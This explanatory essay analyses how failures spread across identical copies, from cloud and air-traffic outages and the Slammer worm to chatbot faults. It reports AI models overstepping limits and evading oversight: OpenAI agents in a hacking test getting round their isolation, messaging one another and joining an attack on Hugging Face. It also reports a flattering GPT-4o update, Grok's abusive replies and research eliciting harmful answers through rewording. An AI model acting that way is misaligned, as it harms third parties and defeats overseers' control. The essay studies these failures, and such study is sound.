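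Giving each copy its own data feed doesn't prevent a shared failure if the feeds deliver the same data, as they are supposed to. Rolland and Schneider (2022) point out in *Lessons Learned in PRA Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* that a nuclear plant's redundant channels receive similar readings at around the same time unless a sensor has failed. A broken sensor might protect one channel by giving it a different input.

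Much simpler equipment can also fail together with its backup. In October 2026 a Google data centre in Britain lost its electricity supply and its emergency generators did not start, according to Google Cloud (2026). Technicians had disconnected one of its two main cables for repairs, and then the other failed. The disconnected cable still carried voltage on the supplier's side, where the sensors were. Two controllers, one active and one on standby, used identical logic and the same sensors, so both registered a healthy supply and neither started the generators. The batteries ran out within minutes, and customers had problems for about six hours.

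Restarting the British flight-plan system did not work, because the bad plan stayed in the queue and was sent again each time. Google's policy, stored in a database, and CrowdStrike's file, stored on disk, had also survived each restart. The British system's log recorded an error but did not identify the plan that caused it. On-site engineers tried the standard procedures and then called a more specialised colleague, who eventually had to drive in through heavy traffic to restart the hardware.

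NATS stored four hours of flight data to give engineers time to fix a fault before it affected traffic. The engineers contacted the manufacturer four hours and seven minutes after the failure. The manufacturer then got the bad message isolated in 19 minutes, before anyone understood what was wrong with it. NATS accepts that an earlier call would most likely have shortened the incident, and Computer Weekly's *Final report on Nats calls for improvements to contingency process* says that an independent review also recommended involving suppliers much sooner.

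Automatic processing resumed just under six hours after the failure. By then NATS had limited traffic to a small fraction of normal, because staff could not type in flight plans fast enough. iTnews' *Duplicate waypoint name caused UK air traffic outage* reports more than 1,500 cancelled flights.

A backup running different software might have kept running, although independent programmers could still have made the same mistake. A cheaper solution would have been for the backup to set aside the last message the main system received and pass it to a person. NATS points out that its system can't ignore a difficult flight plan, since controllers need to know about every aircraft. But staff could have entered this one by hand, and NATS acknowledges that removing the message would have been better than shutting down.

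### Staged code and staged data

A *staged rollout* releases new code to a few copies first, and to the rest only if those work. This protects well against flaws that any ordinary input triggers. If the code crashes at startup or whenever a customer logs in, the first few copies will soon fail and the company can stop the release. But if only a particular input triggers the flaw, the rollout may finish before that input exists.

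Let $c(t)$ be the share of copies with the flawed code at time $t$, and $d(t)$ the share that have received the input that exposes the flaw. A copy fails only if it has both. If the code and the data spread independently, the share that has failed is about

$$c(t)\,d(t).$$

For an everyday input, $d$ is 1 from the start, so failures spread only as fast as the code. At Google, $d$ was 0 throughout the code rollout, and nothing failed. On 12 June, $c$ was already 1 and $d$ went from 0 to 1 within seconds. Only a staged rollout of the data would have spread the failures out over time. The same applies to a change in the instructions given to an AI model, which can affect every running instance even if the model doesn't change.

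Good results before the bad input arrives are weak evidence, even when there are a lot of them.

| | Google Cloud | CrowdStrike | UK air traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from release of the code to failure | 14 days | 142 days | Nearly 5 years |
| Earlier successes | Rollout in every region | Stress test and four sets of rules | More than 15 million flight plans |
| Input that exposed the flaw | Policy with blank fields | Rule that used the 21st value | Repeated waypoint code, with several other conditions |

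The British record isn't very comforting for a system that can disrupt a whole country's air traffic, though it sounds the most reassuring. The system handled 15 million plans in five years, or three million a year. Even if every plan had been a fair test, a clean record of that length would show with 95 percent confidence only that such failures happen less often than about once every 20 months.

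Staging the data also makes the response easier. If Google had sent the new policy to one region and waited ten minutes, its engineers would have seen that region fail and could have stopped the copying without knowing the cause. In the actual outage, they were working on the problem within two minutes, but the bypass took 40. The delay between stages only has to be long enough for engineers to notice a problem, not to diagnose or repair it.

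Google's report suggests another solution, a *feature flag*, a switch that keeps new code inactive until the company turns it on. With the flag off, the blank fields would have had no effect. Google could then have turned on the new checks for a few internal projects, and the first of these would have revealed the flaw. The flag allows a second staged rollout of the code, after the data is in place.

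Neither method works unless the first group includes copies that will fail. CrowdStrike's file crashed Windows machines with the relevant versions of Falcon so reliably that a handful of test machines would have been enough. If a file crashes only 1 percent of machines, perhaps those with an unusual printer driver, a company that picks its test group at random needs about 300 machines for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one crash. If the file crashes one machine in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000. The failure must also appear before the next stage begins. A rule that does nothing until the following Monday could pass through every stage before then and fail everywhere at once.

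### The case for speed

Security companies have good reason to send data quickly, because attackers may start using a new method within hours and a computer without the latest rules may not recognise it. CrowdStrike describes its rules as a way to respond at "operational speed". Customers could choose to run an older version of Falcon's code, but they could not choose to stay on older rules. A customer who stayed two versions behind would still have received the July file, and their computers would have crashed if that version dated from February or later.

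How much delay is worthwhile depends on how often updates are bad and how fast attackers work. Suppose a fraction $q$ of updates would crash every copy. The company could prevent nearly all of that damage by testing each update on a very small group for $h$ hours, but the other machines would lack the new protection during that time. If attackers compromise a fraction $a$ of these machines per hour, and a compromised machine costs as much as a crashed one, staging is worthwhile when

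$$q > a h.$$

If one update in 10,000 is bad and the test takes an hour, the delay is worthwhile unless attackers would compromise more than one machine in 10,000 during that hour, or 850 machines in a fleet of 8.5 million. A ten-minute test, which is probably long enough to notice that computers are crashing, raises the limit to about 5,100 machines an hour. A fast-spreading worm might exceed this, and a stolen database can do far more harm than a crashed computer, so some updates may deserve a quicker route, though most rules probably don't stop anything that urgent.

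CrowdStrike's July update was meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques, so delaying it by a few hours would have done very little harm.

The need for speed does even less to justify an outage at Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare explains, its engineers were gradually introducing a security change to protect customers when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't cope with it. Switching the tool off was minor housekeeping, but they did it through a system that reaches every server within seconds, and this exposed a dormant bug. According to InfoQ (2026), the failure affected about 28 percent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes.

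### What the companies changed

Cloudflare had a similar failure 17 days earlier. A change to a database's permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect bots (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare distributed the file across its network, and the software that handled traffic failed when it received the file. InfoQ reports that the outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes. After the December failure, Cloudflare said the main thing the two incidents had in common was the ability to change settings worldwide within seconds.

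By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that releases most settings in stages, monitors the results and automatically reverses a change that causes trouble. Its programs also now keep using the last working version of a data file if they can't read a new one. This fallback protects every copy even if the bad file reaches them all at once, so it doesn't depend on any warning. A program may run on old data for a while, but that is usually much better than not running at all.

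If no old version is available, Cloudflare decides case by case whether a program should block traffic or let it through without the failed check. Google promised that Service Control would let requests through if one of its checks fails. That is sensible for a usage limit but would be dangerous for a check on who may read a customer's files. NATS had a stronger reason to stop, because false information about an aircraft's route could contribute to a collision.

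CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made Falcon check that a value exists before reading it. It also began testing each new set of rules, releasing it in stages, and letting customers control when and where they receive it. NATS installed a fix for the waypoint problem within three weeks. Google promised to copy data around the world incrementally, even where the business would prefer all regions to have the same data immediately.

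These changes take time to reach every part of a large company. In February 2026, a change to a safety filter's settings disrupted all of Google's Gemini AI models on its cloud service for almost two hours, because they all depended on that filter. Google Cloud's report does not make clear whether the change was released in stages, but the company again promised stricter checks on rollouts.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* plausibly suggests that companies put off this work because it takes a lot of effort and nobody notices when it succeeds. The work can also go wrong. On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare had another outage while automating the removal of customers' internet addresses from its network, which staff had previously done by hand. The automation was part of the company's program to make such changes safer (Cloudflare, 2026).

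## One AI model answering millions of users

A flaw in a chatbot usually shows up in one conversation at a time, because users ask different things. But a change to the model can reach every user within a day, and social media can show millions of them a question that triggers the flaw.

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A company loads the same model onto many servers, and each running instance is a copy of one design, just as an aircraft or a disk drive is. An instance that gives a bad answer keeps running and may give the next person a good one, so it makes more sense to count failed answers than failed copies.

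Failures are spread out mainly because users send the model different prompts. The conversation so far, any notes the chatbot has saved about the user, and any tools it can use, such as web search, also affect its answers. Even identical prompts can get different answers, because at each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one.

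This randomness can hide a flaw from anyone who asks only once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models whose makers had trained them to refuse. One request was for help with a deceptive email to get someone's bank details. They first looked at the single answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, then drew 10,000 random answers to each request.

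| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when always picking the likeliest word | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another AI model judged which answers were harmful. Its false alarms alone probably can't explain the results, although with 10,000 answers per request even a very rare mistake could matter. If every answer it marked harmful for Olmo were a false alarm, its error rate on that model would be only about one in 50,000. That is far too low to account for the figures for Llama or Qwen, unless the judge made many more mistakes on them.

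With a language model, unlike an ordinary program, one user's harmless answer is fairly weak evidence that the same prompt is safe for the next user.

### One bad answer in ten million

Suppose a chatbot answers a billion prompts a day, and one answer in ten million shows a particular flaw. If users write their prompts independently, the first bad answer comes after about 14 minutes on average, and about 100 more follow each day. A pre-release test of 10,000 prompts would have had a one in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. The company would have needed about 30 million test prompts for a 95 percent chance.

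The failure rate stays constant, as it does with other independent chance triggers. If the company takes three days to respond, about 300 more users therefore get a bad answer. If users recognise and report only one case in 100, the first report comes after about a day instead of 14 minutes.

Small differences in wording can make these averages misleading. Angell and colleagues consider a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and conclude that it would on average produce at least one harmful output each day. The average is one, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63 percent, so more than a third of days would have none.

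### Forecasting the worst prompts

Nobody can run a billion test prompts before every release, so researchers have tried to predict rare failures from small tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the fact that a prompt that has never produced a bad answer can still have a small chance of producing one, which they call its *elicitation probability*. Most prompts in a test have a tiny elicitation probability, but researchers can use the highest values to estimate how quickly the worst case gets worse as the number of prompts grows.

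The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test prompt.
2. Convert it into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to the point where $S = 1/n$. That is the score to expect from the worst of $n$ prompts, and it converts back into a probability.

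Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The straight line then predicts a chance of about one in 460 for the worst in 10,000 and one in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen no bad answers.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, they had another model write 100,000 prompts. They made forecasts from as few as 100 prompts and checked them against sets of up to 90,000. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72 percent were that close, and the average error was a factor of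 about 50, so some of the rest must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72 percent of the time.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, because that takes only one calculation. A model can express the same information in many other ways, so the true risk is higher. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

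Jones and colleagues also looked at instructions, which matter because businesses often build products on somebody else's model. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each. Some of the choices involved gaining power or avoiding being switched off. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of five percentage points. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not reveal much about what it would do in a real job.

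Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way to measure the chance of any harmful answer to a given prompt. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, draw $k$ answers from this unsafe version, and correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the original model would write it, and $q(x_i)$ is the probability that the unsafe version would. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 answers, the researchers could estimate risks of about one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling of the same size would find no harmful answers 95 percent of the time. The method requires access to the model's internal workings,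 which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

With an estimate of $Q$ for each of many prompts, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts has a risk above some threshold $\tau$ is

$$1 - P(Q \le \tau)^n.$$

If one prompt in 100,000 is above the threshold, the chance of seeing at least one is about 1 percent in 1,000 prompts, 63 percent in 100,000, and more than 99.99 percent in a million.

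The formula did well when the researchers used 30 percent of 7,725 prompts to predict the risk in the other 70 percent, but those prompts were 25 rewordings each of 309 requests. If the researchers split the rewordings at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request would have appeared in both groups, which made the task easier than predicting what the public will ask. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real queries also spans six orders of magnitude, whereas Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three.

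### When users share a prompt

Raising $P(Q \le \tau)$ to the power $n$ assumes that each prompt is an independent draw. This assumption fails when people copy prompts from one another.

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is bad, in that the model fails on it half the time. If a million users each write their own prompt, they will send about ten bad ones and see about five failures, probably at widely separated times. If the million users instead share 1,000 prompts that are going around online, with 1,000 users for each, the chance that at least one of these prompts is bad is only about 1 percent, but a bad one would produce about 500 failures. The expected number of failures is still five. In the formula, $n$ should then be 1,000, the number of separate prompts, rather than the million queries the chatbot answers.

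A circulated prompt works like a shock in the binomial failure rate model that nuclear analysts use. Everyone who tries the prompt is exposed to the same flaw, and each answer fails with probability $Q$. Because the AI samples its answers randomly, some users still get a good one, but if $Q$ is 1 percent and a million people try the prompt, about 10,000 of them get a bad answer.

Real circulation is worse than this example because people share prompts that make the model do something strange or forbidden, rather than random ones. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. A forecast based on ordinary prompts is therefore of very little use for predicting what happens on the day somebody posts a prompt that works.

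The chance of a harmful answer also depends heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to about one in five. People who pass on a question in their own words may therefore get very different results, and a company that blocks only the exact text of a bad prompt does little to prevent harmful answers.

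### The seahorse emoji

In September 2025, many people asked ChatGPT whether there was a seahorse emoji. There isn't one, but Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* describes how the chatbot said yes, offered a string of fish, horse and dragon emojis, and corrected itself after each one. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* traces the craze to a post on 6 September. The timestamp in the benchmark's release number suggests that SeahorseBench was testing six other models by 10 September. Its examples include wrong answers from two Chinese models.

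The flaw existed before the craze, since Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released in May, gave Tangermann a similar answer. For months the model would have failed only when someone happened to ask about this one missing emoji, and a user who got a confused reply had little reason to tell anyone.

People make the same mistake. According to Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026), many people clearly remember a seahorse emoji on their phones, although the body that approves emoji declined a proposal for one in 2018. (The seahorse in the title was a small one on a 1988 Japanese word processor, which hardly any of these people can have used.) The researcher Theia Vogel, quoted in *LLMs and the seahorse emoji*, suggests that models may have picked up the false memory from human writing. Or they may have made the same reasonable guess as people do,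 since so many other sea creatures have an emoji.

*Is there a seahorse emoji?* credits Brian Huang with a more mechanical explanation for the repeated corrections. Before producing a symbol, the model builds an internal pattern that combines "seahorse" and "emoji". The last step converts that pattern into a symbol that exists, so the model outputs something similar, such as a horse or a tropical fish. The model can then detect that the symbol is wrong, but its next attempt has the same problem.

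The heise article *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* found that Google's Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly, while Claude did little better than ChatGPT. Gemini referred to Vogel's blog post on the phenomenon. It may have found the post through web search, and without that search its model might have shown the same flaw.

Models from 2026 do better, but not reliably. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, five of six models were right at first. The sixth, Kimi K2.5, changed its answer after seeing the others' replies. In another run published by Opper, Kimi K2.5 was right from the start and GPT-5, the model behind the original craze, was wrong. In Opper's *what color is the seahorse emoji?*, four models got a more leading question. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 answered that there was no such emoji, but Gemini 3.5 Flash called it orange and Grok 4.3 called it blue. These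 are single answers, so they don't show how often each model fails, but they suggest that a developer can't be sure the flaw is gone after one correct reply to the famous version of the question.

The seahorse question did no harm, but a prompt that gets the model to give dangerous instructions could spread in the same way. The early posts would be a poor warning, because they would tell everyone what to type. A company that explains a bad prompt before fixing the flaw may turn an individual trigger into a shared one, whereas an airline can announce that a part has cracked without causing more cracks.

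### The flattering update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, encouraged impulsive decisions, and reinforced anger and doubt. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users had the old version back by Tuesday morning and paying users were due to get it later that day.

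OpenAI took about three days to introduce its first countermeasure and five to fully reverse the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. Even if each used the chatbot only once a week, about 180 million would have used it between Friday morning and Sunday night, though some would have used a different model.

The flattery probably came from how OpenAI combined the measures it used in training. The company rewards a model for answers that score well on these measures, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreeable answers. The company thinks this measure and several other changes, each of which had looked good by itself, together weakened the main measure that had kept flattery in check.

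OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, as in a staged rollout, and they seemed to like it. But the test measured approval, and the update's flaw was flattery, which users tend to like, at least for the first few days. A larger or longer test with the same measures might have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had good results from its other tests but no formal test for flattery, and it went ahead with the release. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release. The testers' concerns were the closest thing to an early failure, and acting on them before the rollout would have protected every user.

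An outage like the one that hit Google's Gemini models in February 2026 would have been much easier to notice. A flattering answer looks like a normal answer, and the person who receives it may be the least likely to complain.

### Grok's old instructions

Changing a model's standing instructions is faster than replacing the model, which is why OpenAI did it first. That speed is also a risk, because bad instructions take effect just as quickly. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on the social network X. xAI said in its apology that a code change had restored old instructions for Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending politically correct people. The instructions were active for about 16 hours before xAI stopped the replies.

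The bad instructions took effect all at once and applied to every reply during those hours, but most replies were probably unremarkable. An instruction to match the tone of a post does little harm when the post is about football. The failures were spread over the day because the posts that triggered abusive replies came one at a time.

Anyone on X could also see Grok's replies, whereas ChatGPT users saw only their own conversations and would have had to compare notes to notice a pattern. This difference, and the fact that praise for Hitler is much harder to mistake for good service, probably help explain why xAI acted within a day and OpenAI needed three. But public failures also let people who enjoy provoking a chatbot see which posts worked and try something similar.

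### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers than usual, while others noticed nothing. Anthropic later traced this to three separate faults in the systems that run the models. It explained them in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for extremely long inputs. The fault at first affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to the way Anthropic distributed requests made it much more common, and two days later it affected 16 percent in the worst hour.
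- On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips caused them to choose very unlikely words now and then. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English answers, and computer code contained obvious errors.
- At about the same time, a change to Anthropic's code set off a dormant fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. This disturbed the step that picks out the likeliest next words, and it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

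Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so instances of the same model are less alike than they seem. This variety protected most users, but it also meant that people reported different symptoms at different rates depending on where their requests went. Anthropic said the reports "didn't point to any single cause" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025).

The routing fault was especially confusing because it was "sticky": once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, the same user's follow-up messages would probably go there too. One person could have repeated problems while a colleague using the same model for similar work had none, and each would doubt the other's account.

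A small fault is also hard to separate from ordinary bad answers. Suppose 5 percent of answers normally disappoint people, and the routing fault spoiled half of the answers it affected. When it affected 0.8 percent of requests, it would have raised the share of disappointing answers from 5 to about 5.4 percent, which nobody would notice from complaints alone. When it affected 16 percent of requests, the share would have been nearly 13 percent. The change on 29 August probably made the fault possible to find by making it much worse.

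Another possible explanation for users was that Anthropic was cutting quality to save computing power. *17th September 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's denial that it ever does this because of demand or the time of day.

Stray Thai and Chinese characters were the plainest symptom, and on 2 September, eight days after that fault began, Anthropic reversed the setting that produced them. It now tests for such characters before releasing a change. Fixes for the various faults continued until 18 September, according to the timeline in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*.

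| | GPT-4o update | Grok's instructions | Claude's routing fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers exposed to the change | All from the new version | All replies on X | 0.8%, later up to 16% |
| Time until the first countermeasure | About 3 days | About 16 hours | 30 days |
| Time until the end of the problem | About 5 days | About 16 hours | 44 days |

A partial failure gives a company more time because it harms fewer users each day, but the company may use up that time without knowing it has a problem. If the routing fault had stayed at 0.8 percent for the full 44 days, it would have spoiled as many requests as a fault that affected everyone for about eight and a half hours. The actual total was higher because of the surge at the end of August.

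### Models from different companies

A business worried about depending on one model can use several. This protects it against the faults just described, since the GPT-4o update did not affect Claude and Anthropic's routing fault did not affect ChatGPT. It gives less protection against mistakes the models share.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten sets of test questions, with five attempts at each question. For every pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. Some agreement would occur by chance, especially on questions with one tempting wrong answer, so they corrected for it with

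$$\kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E},$$

where $A$ is the observed rate of shared wrong answers and $E$ is the rate expected if the two models made their mistakes independently. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

Comparing the meaning of two models' answers to open-ended questions didn't help identify which pairs were safest to combine, because $\kappa$ was about 0.14 for both the most similar and the least similar pairs. Measuring shared patterns in the text worked better. This measure is based on how much space a file-compression program saves by compressing two texts together, which is greater when the texts share more patterns. After a correction for how often each character appears, $\kappa$ fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing unlike models might therefore cut the excess of shared mistakes by about half,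 although the study observed existing pairs and did not test whether a team of unlike models performs better.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a much higher figure for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Taken literally, this makes the three models together worth about 1.2 independent forecasters:

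$$\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.77} \approx 1.2.$$

That is probably too pessimistic. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Three forecasters who said 50 percent every time would have perfectly correlated errors, because the same events would surprise all of them. Part of the 0.77 therefore reflects how hard the future is to predict, and would remain even if the models had no flaw in common. All three models also overestimated how likely events were, which does look like a shared weakness. The models are old, and newer ones may differ.

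Neither study measured timing. The researchers supplied the shared trigger themselves by giving every model the same questions. In ordinary use, two companies' models may get all the same questions wrong but fail months apart. If both are wrong about a certain drug, one may fail when a nurse in Leeds asks about it in March and the other when a student in Osaka asks in June.

The overlap becomes dangerous when something sends the same question to both models. A viral prompt can do this, as the seahorse question did within days, and so can a safety check. If a hospital has a second model review each answer from the first, the reviewing model receives the same question seconds later, like the backup in Britain's flight-plan system. If each model were wrong about 5 percent of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about one question in 400. If the second model were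 also wrong on half of the questions the first got wrong, both would be wrong on about one in 40.

When the triggers are separate, shared errors can be useful. A company that hears of a rival's model giving dangerous advice can ask its own model the same question, possibly before any of its users do. The more the two models' errors overlap, the more likely this check is to find an error.

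## Failures that spread from copy to copy

A failing copy can send other copies a message, a heavy load or a piece of code that makes them fail too. Users can have a similar effect on a chatbot by passing a bad prompt to one another. The first failure still comes before the rest, so there is a warning window, but its length depends on how fast the failures multiply.

### Doubling time

Suppose one copy fails and the number of failed copies then doubles in every period of length $d$. After time $t$, the number is

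$$n(t) = 2^{t/d}.$$

Setting this equal to the fleet size $N$ and taking logarithms gives the time it takes to reach every copy:

$$T = d\,\log_2 N.$$

If the number of failed copies starts at one and doubles every day, a fleet of 1,000 lasts 10 days and a fleet of a million lasts only 20. In the fleet of 1,000, only 32 copies have failed after five days, but about half the fleet fails on the last day.

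If the owners recognise the flaw at the $k$th failure and want to keep losses below a share $s$ of the fleet, their warning window is

$$W = d\,\log_2\frac{sN}{k}.$$

The owners of the imaginary 1,000-copy fleet need 30 days to ground it. If they recognise the problem at the first failure, they can keep losses below a tenth of the fleet only if the number of failed copies takes at least 4.5 days to double. If they don't recognise it until the tenth failure, the doubling time must be at least nine days.

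Delay also does more damage when failures spread than when independent chance events trigger them. With independent triggers, owners who take twice as long to respond lose about twice as many copies. If spreading failures grow from one to 30 during the response, they would grow to 900 in twice the time.

Doubling can't continue to the end, because fewer and fewer working copies remain. The usual correction is the logistic curve, which slows the growth in proportion to the share of copies still working. The time to reach a share $s$ is then

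$$d\left[\log_2(N-1) + \log_2\frac{s}{1-s}\right].$$

The second term is zero when $s$ is one half, so the simple formula gives the time until about half the fleet has failed. Reaching 90 percent takes about another 3.2 doubling times.

Growth also requires each failure to cause more than one other on average. If that average, $m$, is below 1, the chain dies out after about $1/(1-m)$ failures in total, or five when $m$ is 0.8. Engineers can therefore stop the spread by breaking enough links between copies, even if they don't repair the flaw.

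### AT&T's telephone switches

On 15 January 1990, about half the calls on AT&T's American long-distance network failed for nine hours. The network had 114 switches, large computers that route calls, and AT&T had installed the same new software on all of them in mid-December. Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, passes on the explanation of Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development:

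1. Equipment at the New York switch developed a fault. The switch sent the others a message that it was taking no new calls, and spent four to six seconds resetting.
2. It then went back to work and sent out messages about new calls. When another switch received the first of these, it began updating its records to show that New York was working again.
3. If a second message arrived during the update, the new software failed and the receiving switch shut down to reset.
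4. When that switch recovered, it sent out its own messages about new calls, and the switches connected to it failed in the same way.

The two messages were less than ten milliseconds apart, according to Burke's *All Circuits are Busy Now* (1995). Each switch had a backup processor, but another pair of messages shut that down too.

AT&T had designed the switches to shut down so that a faulty one would not disturb the rest. This recovery procedure suited isolated faults, but it spread a fault that the switches shared. The same thing happened with Microsoft's Azure servers in 2012.

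If the number of affected switches had doubled with every six-second reset, all 114 would have failed within about 41 seconds. The real spread may have been faster, because one switch could disturb many others at once. Burke describes red lines filling the wall display at AT&T's operations center within seconds, at about 2:25 p.m. Engineers had traced the trouble to the new software by late afternoon, according to *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*, but that was too late to prevent the first round of failures.

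The outage lasted so long because each switch recovered within seconds and could then fail again. AT&T ended it by reducing the number of messages between switches. Seese explained that messages arriving further apart would not have triggered the flaw, so under a lighter load each recovery set off fewer new failures. The network became stable at about 11:30 p.m., when fewer people were making calls.

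The software had worked through the busy Christmas season, so a short trial on a few switches might not have revealed the flaw. But a slower rollout could have limited how far the failures spread. The old software double-checked that a switch was back in service and did not have the flaw. If half the switches had still been running the old software in January, they would probably have kept working, and the failures would have had fewer routes through the network.

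### The Slammer worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another through a flaw they share. Slammer, also called Sapphire, used a flaw in Microsoft's database software and began to spread shortly before 05:30 universal time on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, in the first minute. The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses, which they consider a minimum, and found that the worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

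With these figures, the simple formula gives 2.3 minutes and the logistic curve reaches 90 percent after 2.7 minutes. The actual spread slowed after the first few minutes because the worm's own traffic clogged the networks it was using.

Many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, quick by the standards of the time but far too late to protect the machines. On the logistic curve, a complete block after one minute would have limited the infection to about 130 machines, and one after two minutes to about 14,000. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could work against such a worm.

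Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled in about 37 minutes and infected more than 359,000 machines. At a constant doubling rate, spreading from one machine to that many would take about 11.4 hours, long enough for people to notice and respond. Code Red had to wait for an answer from each address it tried. The Slammer worm fitted into a single packet of data and needed no answer, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed.

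A larger fleet can also shorten the doubling time. Slammer tried internet addresses at random, so it found vulnerable machines more often when there were more of them. With 20,000 vulnerable machines instead of 75,000, the doubling time would have been about 32 seconds, and the simple formula would give 7.6 minutes instead of 2.3.

The useful warning came six months before the first infection, when Microsoft released a patch. Owners who had installed it were safe however fast the worm spread.

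### OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, instances of OpenAI's models found a way to leave messages for one another during a test, and hundreds of them joined an attack on another company. They were working as agents, each using software tools to carry out a long task by itself. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 hacking exercises. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

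*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

| Universal time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent posts the first message on the main board |
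| 9 July, about 02:00 | 53 agents have posted |
| 9 July, about 05:00 | 76 agents have posted |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | One agent obtains internal data from Hugging Face's servers |
| 11 July, 08:00–09:00 | More agents join the attack than in any other hour |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
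| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off those that remain |

In the first three hours, the number of agents posting doubled every 31 minutes on average, reaching 53. It rose only to 76 in the next three hours, a doubling time of nearly six hours. The total took five days to reach 1,200, which would have taken less than five and a half hours at the initial rate.

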